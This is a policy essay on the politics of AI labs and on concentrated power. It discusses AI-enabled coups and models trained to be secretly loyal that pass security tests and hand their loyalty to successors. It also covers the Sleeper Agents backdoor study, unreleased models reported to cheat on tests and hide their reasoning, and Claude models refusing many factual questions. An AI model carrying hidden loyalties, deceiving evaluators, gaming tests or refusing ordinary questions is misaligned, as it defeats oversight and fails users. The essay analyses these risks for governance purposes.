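Election money reflects some of the divisions between the companies. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, received about $50 million in the second half of 2025, according to its filing with the Federal Election Commission. Nearly all of it came from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife Anna. OpenAI itself did not contribute. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports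 candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta had committed $65 million to its own committees by that month, according to the *New York Times*.

The two sides opposed each other in New York, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future made Bores its first target, and a committee linked to Public First Action supported him. Legislators elsewhere could conclude that regulating AI attracts both well-funded opposition and well-funded support. That is better for public debate than an industry united against every rule, but a legislator who wants rules that neither side likes may have no comparable source of money.

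### Does division among the companies help the public?

Competitors have the knowledge and the motive to expose one another. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of private emails that neither side would have published otherwise. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

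Rivalry also helped spread the idea of embedded evaluators. Amodei's pledge pressured Altman to match it, and critics could then compare the two companies' terms. OpenAI's programme is narrower than promised, but it might not exist without Anthropic's pledge.

The companies also use the race to argue for rules that suit them. Anthropic has asked for stronger federal regulation, but its own draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. When companies back different bills, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Massachusetts, legislators can compare them, but they may pass none or choose the one that requires the least of the companies.

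Rivals are least likely to expose practices they share. All the leading labs use unreleased models internally, and all benefit from an accord without penalties. A company that criticized either would invite questions about its own conduct. Public authorities therefore need their own right to inspect the labs. They could then use the rivalry by asking each lab which safeguards it has found practical and requiring its competitors to adopt them.

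## Would concentrating AI in fewer hands be safer or more dangerous?

A regulator can use the rivalry between AI labs as leverage only while there are several labs, but some proposals would deliberately reduce their number so that nobody has to race. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat racing as something that makes other dangers more likely and more severe, and concentrated power as a danger in its own right. Giving one group control of the strongest AI to end the race is therefore worthwhile only if that group would be less dangerous than the race.

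### How a few people could seize power

People who seize power illegally normally need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation and let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

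They argue that armies and governments have ordinary reasons to replace staff with faster, cheaper AI systems, and that a general or head of state could make those systems obey one person. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of a single AI model do the officers' jobs, they will probably all obey or all refuse, and the plotter can find out which by testing one copy in private.

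The head of a lab could attempt a coup without holding public office by training a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally until it had an opportunity to act on their behalf. For example, military robots might pass the army's security tests and then carry out a coup once deployed. A secretly loyal model could also act more subtly, by giving advice that always leans slightly towards one group's interests. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, such a model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and few people would be able to notice.

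A group could also gain power because nobody else has equally strong AI. Davidson and his co-authors are most concerned about exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The number of AI copies matters as well as their quality. At full capacity, the 20,000 chips from the earlier training example could produce about ten million tokens a second. If a human expert thinks at ten tokens a second, that equals the output of a million experts working around the clock. Without a comparable model, other people would have weaker tools for finding and repairing security flaws before the group could exploit them.

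*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested one small part of this argument. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. This means a lab could probably hide a trigger in a model, but the experiment does not show that a model could plan or carry out a coup.

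A well-trained model might refuse to help someone seize power. That would protect a country against a lab's customers, but the people who control training can train the model to comply. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want labs to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several outside parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's models could not affect every system.

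Armies may also be slower to give up human control than the argument assumes. A secretly loyal robot is much less useful to a plotter if a person must approve each use of force. But some past coups needed only a few units because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. A government that fears an enemy's automated forces may also deploy its own before testing them thoroughly. The danger grows with each role that people hand over to machines, which gives legislators time to decide which roles people should keep.

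Another doubt is whether a plotter could control such powerful AI, since labs cannot yet do so reliably. But poor control might ruin the plotter's plan without making anyone else safer. A comment under the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter would have to trust the AI and could hardly ask other people to supervise it, so the attempt would make it easier for AI with goals of its own to take power.

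### Models that only their makers can use

Labs already have exclusive access to some of their models. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used a model the company did not plan to release. Anthropic had found the model to be a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. The company described such exploratory models as a standard part of its research.

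By November the gap seemed much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train them at all.

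The sources are anonymous, and they gave no measure of the gap. They worried that the companies could not control the models, some of which cheated on tests or hid their reasoning, and were not worried about a coup. But if a lab withholds a model from customers because it is too dangerous, the lab's leaders can still use it. Some insiders suggested that companies could sell products for science, mathematics or business while keeping the underlying models to themselves. Customers would get many of the benefits, but they could not use the strongest model to check the lab's claims or to defend themselves against it.

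An internal model can also harm outsiders by accident. Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Restricting access to a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but offers much less protection if the model escapes or an executive gives it harmful instructions.

As AI progress speeds up, the same delay before release can leave the public further behind a lab's staff. Suppose the public always gets a model three months after the staff do. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic, those three months contain as much progress as six months did before.

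A lab could let evaluators, security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure use a model under supervision without releasing it to everyone. But choosing who gets access is also a form of power. In June, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules for access to frontier models instead of case-by-case government decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). If the White House alone decided, it could reserve the strongest models for its friends. Clear criteria, with a right of appeal to a court, would make that harder.

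### What changes when three labs become one

Suppose the world has only three AI labs, all equally strong, and they merge. The merged lab can delay a model for a year without losing customers to a competitor. In most of the formal models discussed earlier, fewer racing labs also means a lower risk of catastrophe. But the merger removes the two organisations with the most expertise to expose wrongdoing at the third and the most compute to resist it.

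For example, suppose outside evaluators have a 20% chance of discovering a secret loyalty in a lab's model, and each of the lab's two rivals independently has a 30% chance. The chance that someone discovers it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 61%, before the merger and 20% after it. A lab that tried to seize power before the merger would also have had only a third of the industry's compute while its rivals held the rest, whereas the merged lab has all of it.

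A merger also reduces the number of people who could try to seize power. Suppose each lab's leaders have the same small chance q of trying, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. The chance of a successful seizure is then about 3qs with three labs and qs with one, so merging the three increases it only if s more than triples. Raising s from 10% to 25% would not be enough, but raising it from 10% to 60% would double the chance of a successful seizure.

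Concentration may also make an attempt more likely, because greater power is more tempting. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", according to Euronews (2026), and proposed sharing the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in that proposal, but the temptation would apply to its own leaders as much as to anyone else.

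Rival labs are not a dependable safeguard, though. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced its deal for classified work hours after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing its terms. A government that one lab turns down can go to another. If there were only one lab, the government would have no alternative, but it would have a stronger reason to take that lab over.

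### One national or international project

Altman described three endgames for AI to OpenAI's employees in October, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The fullest account is 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. Countries could set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce safety standards. The labs could in effect merge into an institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, an idea Altman credited to Hassabis. Or one company could pull ahead when its AI learned to improve itself, then use its wealth to deprive everyone else of compute. Altman favoured the agency and called the last option obviously bad.

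The research group Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, examines the case for a merger in the most detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It considers both merging all the Western labs and closing all but the leader. Either would probably reduce racing between Western companies. The reduction might be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete, governments can regulate separate labs, and competition sometimes improves safety.

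Concentrating American AI development could make the rivalry with China safer or more dangerous. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead and so have more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the American model or blockading Taiwan. Stopping would also be politically hard for a project founded to beat China.

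A single AI project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any separate lab and fewer expert critics. It would not need to sell its best models to keep up with a competitor, so everyone else might have to use worse ones. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Forethought's best guess is that this concentration would make centralising do more harm than good, but it stresses that it is very unsure.

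*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a national project, mainly on the grounds that Chinese labs are serious competitors. It acknowledges that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would concentrate power in unprecedented ways. To prevent abuse, it proposes mechanisms similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. But the American president can order a nuclear strike alone, so that chain of command offers much less protection against abuse by a president than by an officer.

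Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become more powerful than the institutions meant to enforce them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

The best argument for a single AGI project is the risk of accidents. In the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and unsafe AIs. Each additional project means another draw, and one unsafe AI could destroy humanity, since attacking is often easier than defending. A co-author replied that one responsible lab could also save everyone, either by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous.

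Suppose each of three labs independently has a 40% chance of learning to build safe AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78%, but the chance that all three do is only 6%. With a single lab, both figures are 40%. Three labs are therefore better if one success can protect everyone, and much worse if one failure can ruin everyone. The author thought that one success would matter more for the next few years, but that one failure could matter more once AI could design weapons that threaten everybody. If that is right, the best number of labs falls over time, but the leading labs will also be more powerful by then and harder to merge against their will.

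OpenAI's charter promises to assist a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, which could end the race at that late stage. OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If it did end the race, the labs would keep checking one another until then and stop racing when a mistake would be most dangerous.

OpenAI's promise to step aside for a competitor depends on its own judgement of that competitor's values and progress. If two labs were almost level, both could continue, because neither would clearly be ahead. OpenAI also seems less committed to the promise than it was in 2018, since its April 2026 principles no longer mention stepping aside, according to Euronews. According to 龙, Altman told employees in October that OpenAI could not give way to its competitors at present. If OpenAI did give way, it would help create the kind of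 single leader its founders feared.

### Other ways to limit power or slow the race

The other proposals keep several labs, or at least do not require them to merge. The table compares their probable effects with those of a single project.

| Remedy | Racing | Power | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single project | Less at home, possibly more with China | Much more concentrated | Checks still work after the project has overtaken everyone else |
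| Separate cloud and model companies | Little change, or more if new labs enter | Less control by cloud giants | Labs can pay for compute without a giant's backing |
| Open weights | Smaller rewards for a short lead | Wider use, but the same owners of compute | Open models stay close to the strongest internal ones, and help defenders more than attackers |
| A public lab beside the private ones | More, if it tries to win | Less dependence on companies, more power for the state | The lab is independent of the government of the day |
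| A common rule for several labs | Slower for all | Several labs remain, but the enforcer gains power | The enforcer can verify compliance and answers to someone else |

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for tools that governments have long used on railways and utilities, including separation between layers of the industry. A separated cloud company would have no model of its own to favour and no reason to exploit a partner lab's confidential plans. It could also cut off a lab that broke the law, though that threat would matter little to a lab with its own data centres.

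Separation would do less to reduce racing between labs. If Google had to sell DeepMind, the new company would need outside investors and customers, and might face more pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to replace the money that large cloud companies now provide. A separate lab could also keep its strongest model to itself as easily as before, so separation reduces the power of cloud owners more than that of lab leaders.

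The signers of Nvidia's letter want open weights so that defenders can match attackers, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are released. Open weights also make it easier for independent researchers to look for hidden loyalties in a model, although inspecting the parameters doesn't directly reveal them. But open weights do little to offset the labs' exclusive access to their unreleased models, because open models trail the best public models by months and the unreleased ones by more. If open models trail public ones by three months and labs hold back their models for four months before release, open models trail the labs' best by seven months.

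A narrower form of sharing would give other labs access to models without giving it to criminals. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* suggests requiring the leading lab to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra chips.) If effective compute for the best models grew tenfold a year, the buyers would be about a year behind at most. The leader would keep an advantage but could not extend it indefinitely. Regulators would need to know about the leader's internal models, because otherwise it could base the limit on a weaker public one.

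Proposals for public ownership of AI companies take different approaches. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes waiting for the companies to fail financially and then converting them into national labs under democratic control. It argues that they could fail because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months.

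Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, and President Trump has said his and Sanders's economic views "aren't that far apart", according to CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which opposes the idea. Public stakes would not necessarily reduce the number of labs, but they would put several of them under one government. A government with equal stakes in every lab would gain nothing when one took customers from another, so as an owner it would have less reason to let them race. But a president who controlled those stakes could influence all the labs at once, which no private owner can do today.

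Other proposals would add a public lab instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", countries other than the AI superpowers, could build frontier models, and that its members would need these models to protect their sovereignty. Such a partnership would make American and Chinese labs less dominant, but it would also add a competitor to the race. A public lab could avoid worsening the race by staying slightly behind the leaders and publishing what it learned about safety, but voters might object to funding a lab that didn't try to lead.

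A practical objection to any public lab is that governments move too slowly. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) responds to a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposal for the US government to build everything from chips to applications. The critique argues that policy reports on AI are often six months out of date, which is a short delay for a government but a very long one in the industry. Slowness is a more serious problem for a lab that has to lead than for one that only needs enough expertise to inspect the leading developers.

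Governments may also take control without choosing any of these plans. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* begins with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and raises the question of when a government would decide a lab was too important to leave in private hands. A takeover during a crisis would probably be quick, leaving officials little time to design safeguards against their own misuse of the lab.

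The common rule has gained prominent supporters, at least in principle. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and weaker labs could still catch up. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Amodei's call for a speed limit had come out hours earlier.

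In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if an independent body sets the thresholds, but fair if each lab decides when its own safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's draft bill is more specific. It would let the US Commerce Department stop training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The department would often have to act on a forecast of harm, and much of the evidence would come from the lab itself.

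Zuckerberg and Huang object that such rules would burden newer developers and let the leaders capture the regulator. A president could also use the power to stop training runs to punish one company or protect another. A common rule therefore needs to limit the regulator too, such as by making it publish its criteria, letting courts overturn its decisions, and banning it from running frontier models for its own purposes.

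### Is there a better number, or a better division of roles?

The case for an intermediate number of labs is that each additional lab improves oversight less than the one before but adds nearly as much accident risk. With the detection rates assumed earlier, the chance of discovering a secret loyalty rises from 20% with one lab to 44% with two, 61% with three and 73% with four. If each lab has an independent 5% chance of a catastrophic accident, the chance of at least one accident rises from 5% with one lab to 10% with two, 14% with three and 19% with four.

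No one has measured either of those rates, so we cannot use this reasoning to find the right number of labs. Formal models of racing also give conflicting results. Two labs that share investors, suppliers or blind spots may check each other less well than two independent ones.

How AI development is divided may matter more than how many developers there are. Forethought suggests a central project that only trains basic models and tests their safety, while several private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. The companies would still compete for customers, but nobody would race to start the largest training run. Because the project could not sell products, it would also have fewer ways to turn its technical lead into money and political influence.

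Forethought proposed that a central project do the main training run and private companies do the further training. This division would be less effective now than when it was proposed, because a growing share of improvement comes from further training, where companies could still race. The central project would also have the newest base model before anyone else, so outsiders would need to inspect how its staff used it.

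An alternative to a single project is to keep several labs but require them to get a central body's approval before training much stronger models. The body would have no frontier model of its own, and no lab could approve its own training, so someone plotting to seize power would have to corrupt both the body and a lab, and would still face rival labs. This division seems better at limiting power than a single project, but it would slow the race only if the body were willing to refuse powerful companies.

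The evidence for such arrangements comes mostly from other fields. CERN has two independent experiments, ATLAS and CMS, that look for the same particles and can check each other's results. A merged AI project could similarly have two teams build models separately and search each other's models for hidden loyalties. But the director of an AI project would control both teams' budgets and might benefit greatly from hiding a loyalty, while physicists have little reason to conceal their findings.

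AI companies are now building an institution that could test part of the idea. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to 龙. It would support evaluators embedded in the labs and set rules for reporting safety incidents. The companies still disagree about whether it should run its own tests or leave them to others. They will also have to decide who appoints its leaders and whether it can stop a training run. If the three companies keep both powers, the authority will be no more independent than their existing safety committees.
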